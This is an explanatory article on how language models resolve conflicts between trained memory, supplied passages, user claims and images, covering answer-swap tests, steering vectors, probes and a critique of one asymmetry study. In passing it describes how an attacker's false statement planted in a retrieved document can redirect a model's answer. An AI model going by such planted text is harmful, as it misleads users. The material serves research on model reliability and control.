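# Why language models are easier to push toward a knowledge source they already prefer than away from it, and what that means for control

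## What does it mean for a model to prefer a source?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, picks one, and repeats. When someone asks it a factual question, it can draw on two sources of information. One is what it learned in training, stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The other is the prompt, which may include a document fetched by a search system, an image, or something the user has just asserted. When the two disagree, models tend to favor one over the other. Experiments in 2026 found that it is easier to push a model further toward the source it already favors than toward the other one, which matters to anyone who wants a model to stick to information they trust.

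*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the disagreement with a minimal example. A model asked for the capital of France answers Paris. This bare question is the clean prompt. The conflict prompt adds a false sentence, "The capital of France is Lyon", before the same question.

The basic terms come from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). **Parametric knowledge**, or memory for short, is what a model can state from its trained weights without help from the prompt (Paris). **Contextual knowledge**, or context, is information supplied in the prompt (Lyon). A **knowledge conflict** occurs when two sources available to the model support incompatible answers. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that also take images,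 so any two of three sources (image, text and memory) can conflict.

A model's **default source** is the one it follows more often in a given kind of conflict when nobody intervenes. **Reinforcing** means pushing the model further toward its default source, and **overriding** means making it follow the other one. Researchers have to measure which source is the default, because it can't be inferred from a description of the model.

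### The answer-swap test

To test which source a model prefers, researchers put a false answer in the passage and check whether the model gives that answer or the one it learned in training. They use a false answer because if the passage correctly said Paris and the model answered Paris, the answer could have come from either source.

Researchers first have to confirm that the model knows the fact. A model that never stored it will repeat the passage because it has no other answer, and this looks just like a preference for context. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports this problem in tests of 31 models. Some of the smaller ones almost never gave the memorised answer to questions about who wrote a book. When asked without any passage, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters got none of the authors right, so they had no memorised answer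 to choose over the passage. On national capitals and official languages, models from about 1.4 billion parameters up recalled at least 85% of the facts, so those questions could show which source the models preferred.

Lou and colleagues therefore test each model on the clean prompt first and keep only the questions it gets right. For the examples they use to build their intervention, they also require correct answers to four paraphrases. Longpre and colleagues used a weaker check. They kept questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage in view, which a model can do by reading the answer in the passage.

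The next step is to swap the answer in the passage for a different one. Longpre and colleagues wrote software that finds questions whose answer is a named person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaces every mention of that answer, usually with something of the same type. In a passage on how the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, "Germany" becomes "Taiwan". If the model still answers "Germany", it is using memory. Some resistance to the swapped text may be due to its prose, which is a little clumsy. The researchers judged 84% of their same-type swaps fluent, against 98% of the original passages.

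Finally, Lou and colleagues search up to the first 256 tokens (fragments of text) of each response for the two candidate answers. They label the response "memory only", "context only", "both", or "neither", then count the labels. NQ-Swap pairs real search questions with swapped passages, and MacNoise pairs questions with doctored retrieved text. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, before any intervention.

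| Dataset | Memory only | Context only | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 33.7% | 49.4% | 16.9% |
| MacNoise | 46.1% | 27.3% | 26.6% |

The same model defaults to context on one dataset and to memory on the other. "This model prefers context" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the kind of conflict. Results vary even more widely across the literature. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts Longpre's experiment, in which models answered from memory in 47% of cases, with a later one that used fluent false passages, in which models followed the context 96% of the time.

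Longpre and colleagues summarize the counts with the memorization ratio, which is the number of memory answers divided by the total number of memory and context answers. A ratio above 0.5 means that the model defaults to memory. Llama's ratio is 0.41 on NQ-Swap and 0.63 on MacNoise. The ratio excludes the counts in the last column of the table, which are not small.

That column also includes some replies in which the model did choose one source. One NQ-Swap question asks when the first Ninja Turtles came out, and the planted answer is 1999. At one setting of the intervention, Llama replied that the first comic dated from 1984, not 1999. A reader would say that Llama answered from memory, but the string search labels the reply "both" because it contains both dates. To see how much this matters, Lou and colleagues had a second language model label 100 outputs from each of four datasets without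 seeing the first set of labels. The memory-only and context-only shares changed by at most four percentage points. The string search is therefore accurate enough to measure large effects, but a discrepancy of that size could hide a small difference between two directions of steering.

### Following a source and being right

The source a model prefers is not necessarily the one it should follow. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the Argentine men's football team, world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final has an outdated memory, and a user who puts the result in the prompt wants the model to follow the context. An attacker who hides a false statement in a document the model will read also wants it to follow the context.

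*Task Matters* (2025) reports that the same passage can help or harm a model's performance, depending on whether the task calls for the supplied text or for general knowledge. For this reason, *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for geographic questions, labels each claim in an answer separately for faithfulness to the supplied context and for correctness about the world.

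In the answer-swap test, the planted answer is false by construction and memory is always right, so a model that favours its memory looks the same as one that favours whatever is more plausible. The experiments of Tang and colleagues have a similar ambiguity. Their "forward" direction points toward the source that the benchmark treats as reliable, which is the image when an image is involved and memory when a text contradicts world knowledge. Only measuring the model's default can show whether it also follows that source when left alone.

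### What researchers change inside the model

The interventions act on the model's internal state, so this section briefly describes the model's internal structure. The description follows the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

A model processes text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of **layers**. A token's **activation** at a given layer is the vector that represents it there.

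Each layer has two parts. The **attention** block moves information between positions in the text. In the French example, this is how "Lyon" in the passage can affect the processing at the end of the question. The **MLP** (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the information at each position separately, and often retrieves stored facts, such as the link between France and Paris. This division of labour usually holds, but there are exceptions. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

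Both blocks *add* their output to the activation and leave what was there in place. An activation is therefore a running total of everything that earlier parts of the network have contributed, and a researcher can add a contribution too. That contribution is a **steering vector**: a direction added to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. Lou and colleagues make theirs as follows:

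1. Run many clean prompts through the model, record the activation of the last token at one chosen layer, and take the average.
2. Do the same with the matching conflict prompts.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector, *v*.

Averaging washes out most of what is peculiar to France or to any other single question, and the subtraction keeps whatever differs consistently between the two kinds of prompt. To use the vector, they take the activation *h* of a new conflict prompt at the same layer and replace it with

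*h′ = h + αv*

where *α* is the **steering strength**, the number that multiplies the vector. Positive values push toward memory, negative values push toward context, and zero leaves the model alone.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a clean average of (2, 1) and a conflict average of (0, 3). Then *v* is (2, −2). Adding it at strength 1 to a typical conflict activation gives (2, 1), exactly the clean average. A strength of 0.5 goes halfway, and −1 gives (−2, 5), which is further from the clean average than where it started. Large strengths in either direction produce activations that neither kind of prompt would normally produce, and eventually the output turns to nonsense. Doubling the length of *v* halves the strength *α* needed for the same push, so a strength of 3 in one experiment and 30 in another are comparable only if both used the same vector.

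What the vector captures depends on which prompts are contrasted. Lou and colleagues' conflict prompts add both a passage and a false claim to the clean prompts. To separate the two effects, they built other vectors by contrasting the bare question with irrelevant passages and with passages that agreed with the model's memory. On one dataset, the original vector raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the irrelevant-passage vector raised it to 74.0%. So the conflict itself contributes something, but a good part of the effect seems to come from a direction that marks the presence of any passage.

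Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, avoid this by using a passage on both sides of the subtraction. Both passages mention the false answer, but only one states it as fact. When the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica), one passage places the ridge in the Americas, and the other mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The researchers subtract the average for the passages that state the false answer from the average for the irrelevant ones. Here too, a positive strength pushes toward memory and a negative one toward context.

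Successful steering shows that the direction causally influences the answer, but not how the model normally decides. Barez and colleagues point out that the added vector may disturb several things at once or work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

The other tool is the **probe**, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and turns it into a prediction. Tang and colleagues train probes to predict from a token's activation whether the model is dealing with a conflict between sources, and which two sources conflict. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. One way to check whether the model uses the information is to steer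 along the direction the probe found.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Tang and colleagues report that reinforcing a model's implicit source preference is far easier than enforcing the opposite source. This is a claim about going with or against the default. Farahani and colleagues report that copying an answer from context is easier to induce than recalling one from memory. This is a claim about context and memory, whichever of them the model prefers. (What counts as "easier" is a question in its own right, since the answer can depend on whether one counts percentage points, allows for headroom, meaning how far a rate can still rise before it reaches 100%, or uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which puts equal pushes from different starting points on one scale.)

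The two claims sound alike, and where context is the default they make the same predictions:

| | Push toward context | Push toward memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Context is the default** | Reinforces. Both claims predict the easier push. | Overrides. Both claims predict the harder push. |
| **Memory is the default** | Overrides. Default claim: harder. Context claim: easier. | Reinforces. Default claim: easier. Context claim: harder. |

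The context claim and the default claim contradict each other in the bottom row. An experiment in which context is always the default cannot distinguish between them, however large the asymmetry. Conflicts in which memory is the default, such as Llama on MacNoise, can. A conflict between an image and a text can also distinguish between them. Both sources are context, so the context claim makes no prediction, but the default claim predicts that the model will be easier to push toward one source than the other.

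## Which source do models follow when nobody intervenes?

Given the same question and the same false document, some models mostly repeat the document, while others mostly give the answer they learned in training. A single model can also do either, depending on how well it knows the fact, how the prompt is worded, and whether the contradiction comes from a document or a user.

### Same questions, different models

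*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six of the leading models of the time on 1,294 questions in six areas, including drug doses, Olympic records, recent news and place names. The researchers used the answer-swap test, asking each question first without a document and then with one in which they had changed the answer. The table covers the cases in which the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong.

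| Model | Kept its own answer | Followed the document | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

On these questions, GPT-4o defaults to context and Claude Opus defaults to memory. Claude Sonnet has no clear default because the margins of error on its two rates overlap.

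Wu and colleagues found that when Claude Opus was wrong and the document was right, the model followed the document 90.1% of the time and kept its own answer 4.2% of the time, so it does not prefer memory in general. GPT-4o's figures were almost the same (90.3% and 4.1%). The two models differ a lot in how well they resist a false document, but they accept a true one about equally often.

The document's plausibility explains part of this. The researchers multiplied drug doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and altered names to varying degrees, for example changing "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". The further the altered answer was from the truth, the less often models adopted it.

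Models also follow a document less when they are more confident in their own answer. For the three models that expose token probabilities, Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to its own answer without a document. The slope between confidence and the rate of following the document ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject. At the steepest slope, a model was 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document for every ten points of added confidence. Going from no confidence to complete confidence would then lower the rate by only 45 points, so a model can still follow a document that contradicts an answer it is quite sure of.

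Later work suggests that a model's confidence is a weaker guide when the model has to state it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure facts, models followed a contradicting document more often when their ratings were lower. But the ratings were only weakly correlated with whether the model knew the fact (0.13, or about 2% of the variation). *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reused the ClashEval questions with Llama-3.1-8B, which stated an average confidence of 49% in answers that were right 18% of the time.

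### Facts the model knows and facts it doesn't

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models. It used 3,629 questions about dated news events, some from before the end of the models' training data and some from after. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each question. GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer for 42.7% of the earlier events and 92.0% of the later ones.

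Dates are only a rough guide to what a model knows, so Lai and Huang also asked every question without a passage. The next table splits the earlier events by whether the model answered correctly without one, and gives the share of false passages whose answer the model adopted.

| Model | Knew the answer | Didn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 94.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% |
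| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% |

All five models follow the passage more when they don't know the answer, as expected, since they have little else to rely on. Only the first column, which covers facts they know, shows which source they prefer. On those facts, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini default to memory and the other three default to context.

Models also know some facts better than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* sorts facts by the page views of their subject's Wikipedia article. After GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, a contradicting sentence changed that answer for 94.6% of the obscure facts and 71.0% of the famous ones. (These figures follow the paper's results table, but its discussion attributes the 94.6% to famous facts.) *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*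 (2026) reports that a fact's changeability is a better predictor than its popularity of whether a document will change a model's answer. *Three Regimes* found no such effect when it used page edits as a proxy for changeability, but most of its facts were stable, such as who directed a film.

### How much depends on the prompt

Lai and Huang warned the models in the prompt that the passage might be wrong, and told them to give the answer they believed if the passage contradicted what they knew. This instructs the models to favour memory, so the table doesn't quite show what happens when nobody intervenes.

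*Three Regimes* comes closer to measuring which source models follow without intervention. In its simplest condition, one false sentence precedes each of 450 questions, with no hint about which source to trust. In a second condition, the model answers first, and then the user says that a new source disagrees. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt tells the model to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

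| Model | No instruction | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the results in the first column. GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly unaided, but in a variant where the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong. So whether GPT-5.5 defaults to context or to memory depends almost entirely on the instruction. The condition with no instruction is also ambiguous, because a user who states something and then asks about it may want the model to take the statement as given. A model that does so could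 still answer correctly from memory.

Subtler changes in wording can also have large effects. Lai and Huang's second prompt asked models to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to treat it as the main basis for the answer. On the earlier events, this prompt raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0% and GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. When asked whom Joe Biden picked as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the first prompt but gave the planted name, Julian Castro, under the second.

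To find out which half of the new prompt was responsible, Lai and Huang gave five models 902 questions about recent events and a prompt that put the passage first without asking for a check. Adoption rose in all five. Adding the check brought it back down, though for o4-mini only from 97.3% to 95.6%. The models still had the answers they failed to give. GPT-5.1 had dropped 552 correct answers under the checking prompt, and it recovered 546 of them when a further prompt warned of misleading passages and told it to put its own knowledge first. (Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers as well as writing the passages. A second model agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200, but no human checked the grades.)

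Explicit instructions don't always settle the matter, though. In *Task Matters*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University held the knowledge constant and changed what the task required. They began with claims that each model affirmed under several phrasings while rejecting the alternative. For each claim they prepared a passage that agreed with the model, a passage that contradicted it plausibly, and a passage that contradicted it absurdly. (One of their absurd claims is that an alien dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.) They used this material in five tasks:

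- copying the relevant sentence out of the passage
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from memory alone
- combining memory with the passage
- answering from two passages that disagree

Conflict hardly affected copying but greatly affected answering from memory. Although it was told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 got 89.2% of the memory questions right when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and 33.7% when it was plausibly wrong. Memory also interfered with answering from the passage. When GPT-5.2 had to use the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones it agreed with.

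The researchers report that all six models did worse on passage-only questions when the passage contradicted what the models already knew. But in their detailed figures, Mistral-7B scored higher with plausible contradictions (57.5%) than with agreeing passages (44.8%). The finding about memory questions looks more reliable.

GPT-5.2's 33.7% is also hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.5, which almost always resisted a false sentence when told to use its own knowledge. The difference in test material probably explains much of this gap. *Task Matters* uses questions on which real sources disagree, so the contradicting passage offers a plausible alternative to a belief the model may hold only weakly. The false sentences in *Three Regimes* just give a subject the wrong name or category.

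*Task Matters* also tested whether a passage is more persuasive when it includes a rationale explaining why its answer is right. Adding the rationale raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on passage-only questions from 57.5% to 71.5% and lowered its accuracy on memory-only questions from 15.3% to 7.6%. Because a rationale makes the passage longer, the study also tried repeating the original passage until it was about as long. Repetition helped at least as much as the rationale on passage-only questions and did less harm on memory-only ones. Models may therefore be responding partly to how often a claim appears, and not only to the argument for it.

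There is little evidence on the strongest current models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models in these experiments, and both companies have since released stronger ones. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a single independent researcher who used one-sentence documents. None of these rates comes from the companies' own reports.

### Documents against users

A chat assistant with a search tool can draw on its memory, a retrieved document and the user at the same time. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families in this situation. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life and school arithmetic. One question was where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the correct answer was a bank.

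Each question came in 13 versions. One had no outside claim, and four had a single claim, right or wrong, from either a user or a document. The other eight had one claim from each, in both orders and every combination of right and wrong. The claims were short. A user's might be "The answer is department store, I assume" and a document's "The answer is department store, documents say." Wrong claims used the incorrect answer that the model itself was most likely to give.

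They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *mM* + *uU* + *u′U′* + *dD* + *d′D′*

Here *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly. *M* is 1 if the model got the question right with no outside claim. *U* is 1 if the user makes a claim, and *U′* is 1 if that claim is correct. *D* and *D′* are defined the same way for the document. These five variables are otherwise 0. The coefficients give odds ratios, the factors by which each source multiplies the odds of a correct answer. A correct user claim multiplies the odds by exp(*u* + *u′*) compared with no user claim. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, knowing the answer multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct document claim by 10.5 and a correct user claim by 7.9.

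Dividing the user's odds ratio by the document's shows which has more influence, and a result below 1 means the document does. The result for GPT-4o is 0.75. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio averaged 0.895 and was below 1 in 39. It ranged from 0.43 for a Qwen3 model that reasons before answering to 1.55 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B.

That average combines different orderings of the claims, and order had a strong effect. Each source's share here is its odds ratio divided by the total for all three sources. On the everyday questions, when the document's claim came last, the median share was 35.8% for the document and 19.9% for the user. When the user's claim came last, it was 29.1% for the user and 21.7% for the document. The claim nearer the question had more influence, and its position mattered more than who had made it.

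The wording of the claims may also have favoured documents. On the everyday questions, users "think", "suppose" or "assume", while documents "state" or "indicate". Hedging can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio was about the same on the arithmetic questions (0.84, against 0.85), where users "calculate" and "determine". But when the researchers put the same claims into fuller sentences about the question, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.99, and the preference for documents almost disappeared.

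Memory's share of the total averaged 37.7% for the Llama models and was 77.1% for GPT-4o. (Li and colleagues give 77.1% as the average for the GPT-4o family, but in their table it is the figure for GPT-4o alone. The average with GPT-4o mini included is 64.5%.) These shares are useful for comparing models, but they overstate memory's influence because memory's odds ratio compares knowing the answer with getting it wrong, while a document's compares a correct claim with no claim. Comparing a correct claim with a wrong one would make the document's ratio larger.

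Memory looks weaker in plain counts. On average, models that knew the answer kept it only 31% to 41% of the time when a user or document asserted a wrong one. Models that were wrong accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it keeps fewer than half of its right answers when given wrong claims and accepts at least half of the corrections when it is wrong. Between 67% and 96% of the models met this definition, depending on the dataset and whether the claim came from a user or a document.

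Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, shifted both preferences. The user-to-document ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family, changing its default from users to documents, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. Across both families, models kept 42% of their correct arithmetic answers when given a wrong claim, up from 16% before post-training. On the everyday questions, that share barely changed (34% to 35%).

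Li and colleagues also tried to train models to tell correct claims from wrong ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of questions with correct, wrong and conflicting claims. Afterwards it kept 67% of its right answers when contradicted, up from 18%, but accepted only 65% of correct claims, down from 92%. Some of that change came from following outside claims less often, whether they were correct or wrong. But the model also got better at telling them apart. If it followed correct and wrong claims at the same rate, the two percentages would add up to about 100, and its total rose from 110 to 132.

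### What to measure before calling a source preferred

Rates of following the passage mean little unless researchers have also asked the question without the passage, preferably more than once. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that when three small models answered a question with a misleading passage, they repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time and resisted from memory 4.3% of the time. These figures don't establish an overwhelming preference for context, because the paper compares them with the models' accuracy when given the correct passage (53% to 73% on the same questions), which doesn't show whether the models knew the answers from memory. Longpre and colleagues used the same weak check.

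The memorization ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so researchers need to report those separately. Jeripity Venkata found that such answers accounted for between 22% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 51% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of responses on obscure facts.

A language model used to grade answers has to be checked for bias toward its own memory, because that bias will make it undercount the cases in which a model followed the context. In *Task Matters*, GPT-4o graded answers that were supposed to follow a passage. One passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked a faithful answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

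The default also has to be measured with the same prompt that the intervention will use, because changing the instructions or the order of the sources can reverse it. The test passages should include true ones as well as false ones, because when all of them are false, Claude Opus appears to simply trust its memory.

Even a carefully measured default describes a model's behavior across a set of questions and may be wrong for any one of them. On ClashEval, GPT-4o followed the context on 60.8% of questions and its memory on 32.7%, so its default is context. Pushing it toward context reinforces that default for the set as a whole, but on about a third of the questions it overrides the answer the model would have given from memory. To test whether reinforcing is easier than overriding, researchers need to record how the model answered each question before they pushed it.

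## What did the experiment that reported the asymmetry find?

Tang and colleagues treated one source as reliable in each kind of conflict, pushed models toward it and away from it, and found that pushing toward it worked better. They report this as showing that a model is much easier to push toward the source it already prefers than toward the other one. But they didn't check that models followed the reliable source by default, and in two of the three examples they print, the models did not follow it by default.

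The experiment used three models that take images and text and write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. R1-Onevision and Ocean-R1 are further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters each. Llama-3.2V-11B-cot has 11 billion parameters and comes from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. All three are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

### The three conflicts

Tang and colleagues call a push toward the source they treat as reliable *forward*, and a push toward the other source *reverse*.

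| Conflict | Material | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image against memory | 750 AI-generated images that defy common sense | Image | Memory |
| Image against text | About 1,000 natural images, each with a false description | Image | Text |
| Memory against text | 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with a list of wrong answers | Memory | Text |

The images in the first row show things like a boat sailing on desert sand. For the second row, commercial models wrote descriptions of 80 to 150 words that kept some true details and got at least three things wrong. One picture shows a horse-drawn tram by the sea, but the model described an electrical fire on a double-decker sightseeing bus and wrote that no animals were involved.

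The questions in the third row come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular false beliefs. One asks whether a heart attack is the same as a cardiac arrest (it isn't) and lists five statements implying that it is. The prompt asks whether these statements are the right reasons and tells the model to answer from its own knowledge if they aren't.

Running the three models on this material produced 7,522 reasoning traces, about 2,500 per model.

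### Detecting a conflict during the reasoning

A contradiction in the prompt doesn't affect much of what a model writes. For example, a model given a picture of bananas and blue apples can describe the bananas without trouble. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish *objective conflict*, a disagreement between two sources in the input that is present from the start, from *effective conflict*, which is active at some tokens of the reasoning and not at others.

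To locate the active conflicts, they had GPT-5 split the traces into about 155,000 short checkable claims and label each one as supported or as an instance of one of the three conflicts. Under the labelling instructions, a claim counts as an image–memory conflict if it contradicts the image because the model relied on memory, and as a memory–text conflict if it accepts a false assumption in the text. An active conflict of either type is therefore a place where the model followed the reverse source. The image–text label is looser. It covers any claim that reflects a mismatch between the image and the text, apparently including claims in which the model correctly points out the mismatch.

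Three human annotators checked a tenth of the labels. They agreed well with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't measure how often they agreed with GPT-5.

The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels and scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case of a given conflict above a random case of anything else. Guessing gives 50%. When they used the highest-scoring token in each claim, a linear probe, the simplest kind, reached 93% to 99%, depending on the model and the conflict. A larger probe with three hidden layers did about as well. This suggests that the information lies along directions in the activations, which steering requires.

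A probe running while the model writes would do worse because it couldn't use GPT-5's claim markings, which were added only afterwards. When scored on every token, the linear probe detected between 57% and 94% of conflict tokens at a 10% false positive rate.

Telling the three conflicts apart may also have been easier than it seems. Each had its own prompt format (a four-part answer template, a long false description or a list of wrong answers), so a probe could identify the conflict from the format. This fits the printed examples, in which the probe almost never misclassified one kind of conflict as another but was often wrong about whether any conflict was active, with error rates of up to 25%.

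The probes worked best at layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models and at layer 39 of 40 in the Llama model. Attention-block activity also changed most around these layers, falling in the smaller models and rising in the Llama model. Tang and colleagues call this the "conflict encoding stage" and intervened there. Layer 39 is almost the end of the Llama model, although they put it at 78% of the way through and describe the stage as middle-to-late in all three networks. A vector added at layer 39 passes through only one more layer before the model outputs a token.

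### Three ways to push a model

**Contrastive decoding** runs the model twice at each step, once with the real image and once with a blank one. It then adjusts the model's raw score for each possible next token:

*s′* = *s*(image) + *β*[*s*(image) − *s*(blank)]

Tang and colleagues set *β* to 0.8. Suppose "red" scores 2.0 with the image and 2.5 without it, while "blue" scores 1.8 with the image and 0.5 without it. Without the correction, the model outputs "red". The correction changes the scores to 1.6 for "red" and 2.84 for "blue", so the model outputs "blue". A positive *β* amplifies the image's contribution, so the method is designed to push the model toward the image. It doesn't apply to conflicts between memory and text.

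The steering vector was the average activation of tokens that follow the target source minus the average for tokens that follow the other source. The researchers scaled it to a length of 1 and added it to the activation at a strength of 1.

**Probe guidance** takes the five most likely next tokens, tries each one, and runs the probe on the activation that results. It picks the token with the highest value of

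0.4 ln *p* + 0.6*n*

where *p* is the probability the model gave the token and *n* is the probability, according to the probe, that no conflict is active after it.

Probe guidance can't move a model far from its own choice. Suppose the model's favourite token would certainly lead into a conflict (*n* = 0) and a rival certainly wouldn't (*n* = 1). The rival wins only if 0.4 ln(*p*(favourite)/*p*(rival)) is less than 0.6, so the favourite can be at most about 4.5 times as likely. A second version of the formula in the same paper allows only a factor of 1.8. If a model strongly favours one source, tokens that follow the other source will often be too unlikely to win, and that alone would make overriding the preference harder than reinforcing it.

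### Forward and reverse

A language model judge broke each answer into single factual claims and checked them against the source the tested model was being pushed toward. The *support rate* is the share of claims that agree with that source, and the *contradiction rate* is the share that conflict with it. The *obvious-error rate* counts only contradictions that the judge marked with at least 80% confidence. The judge could also mark a claim "unknown".

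In the forward direction, contrastive decoding produced the largest gains, but only on conflicts between image and memory, where support rose by 15% and contradictions halved. Probe guidance raised support and cut obvious errors by about 30%. Steering reduced errors but rarely raised support for long. In the reverse direction, most of the methods made things worse or had almost no effect. Tang and colleagues found this difference in all three models.

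The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers note that steering may make a model more cautious, and so less likely to make strong claims. A cautious model will contradict a source less often even if it doesn't follow the source more closely.

They also measured the share of tokens at which the probe detected an active conflict. The table gives this conflict rate for two of the models. All the pushes in the table are forward, so successful ones should lower the rate.

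| Model and conflict | No push | Contrastive decoding | Steering | Probe guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, image–memory | 3% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| R1-Onevision, image–text | 10% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| R1-Onevision, memory–text | 15% | n/a | 20% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2V, image–memory | 2% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2V, image–text | 3% | 15% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2V, memory–text | 11% | n/a | 12% | 10% |

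Steering raised the conflict rate in five of the six rows, and contrastive decoding raised it fivefold in one. Probe guidance has an advantage because the probe that chooses its tokens also grades them. It looks best, but even with this advantage it changed the Llama model's rates by at most one percentage point. A summary table in the same paper lists a 67% reduction from probe guidance in that model, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. So forward control was easier than reverse control, but not reliably easy.

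### The true source and the preferred source

Tang and colleagues print three traces in full, each showing what a model does without any push.

In one example, the model is asked whether a picture of fruit contains any blue apples, and the picture does contain some. The model lists blue among the colours of the fruit, but then describes the apples as red and concludes that none are blue. The forward direction here is toward the image, but the model answers from its memory of what apples look like.

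In the heart-attack trace, forward means toward memory. The model correctly explains that a heart attack is a blockage and a cardiac arrest is the heart ceasing to beat effectively. It then goes through the five listed statements, rejects four, and follows the text by adopting the remaining one as its answer, which is that yes, both refer to inadequate blood flow to the heart.

The model followed the forward source only in the tram trace. It identified the horse, rejected the electric bus and the fire, and described the picture.

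The researchers' comment on the blue apples mixes up the two ideas. They write that, given the asymmetry they found, a model that has committed to relying on memory is difficult to steer back to the image. But steering toward the image is the forward direction, which they report as the easy one. In the comment, the easy direction is the one the model is already going in, while in the results it is the one that leads to the truth.

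Three hand-picked examples can't show how often models follow each source. The low conflict rates in the table, 2% to 15% of tokens, don't mean that models rarely depart from the forward source, because most tokens in a long trace have nothing to do with the disputed fact. Even among tokens in checkable claims, the rate doesn't show which source the model followed. The probe flagged 13% of these tokens in the heart-attack trace, where the model got the answer wrong, and 32% in the tram trace, where it got the answer right.

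Other researchers have measured models' default preferences directly, and their results don't justify assuming that the forward source is the preferred one. In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built 2,000 conflicts between an image and a text, each of which the models could read correctly on its own. Most of the 21 models preferred the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is from the same family as two of Tang and colleagues' models, slightly preferred the image. In a sample of 100 questions, it chose the image in 56.3% of the answers that matched either source.

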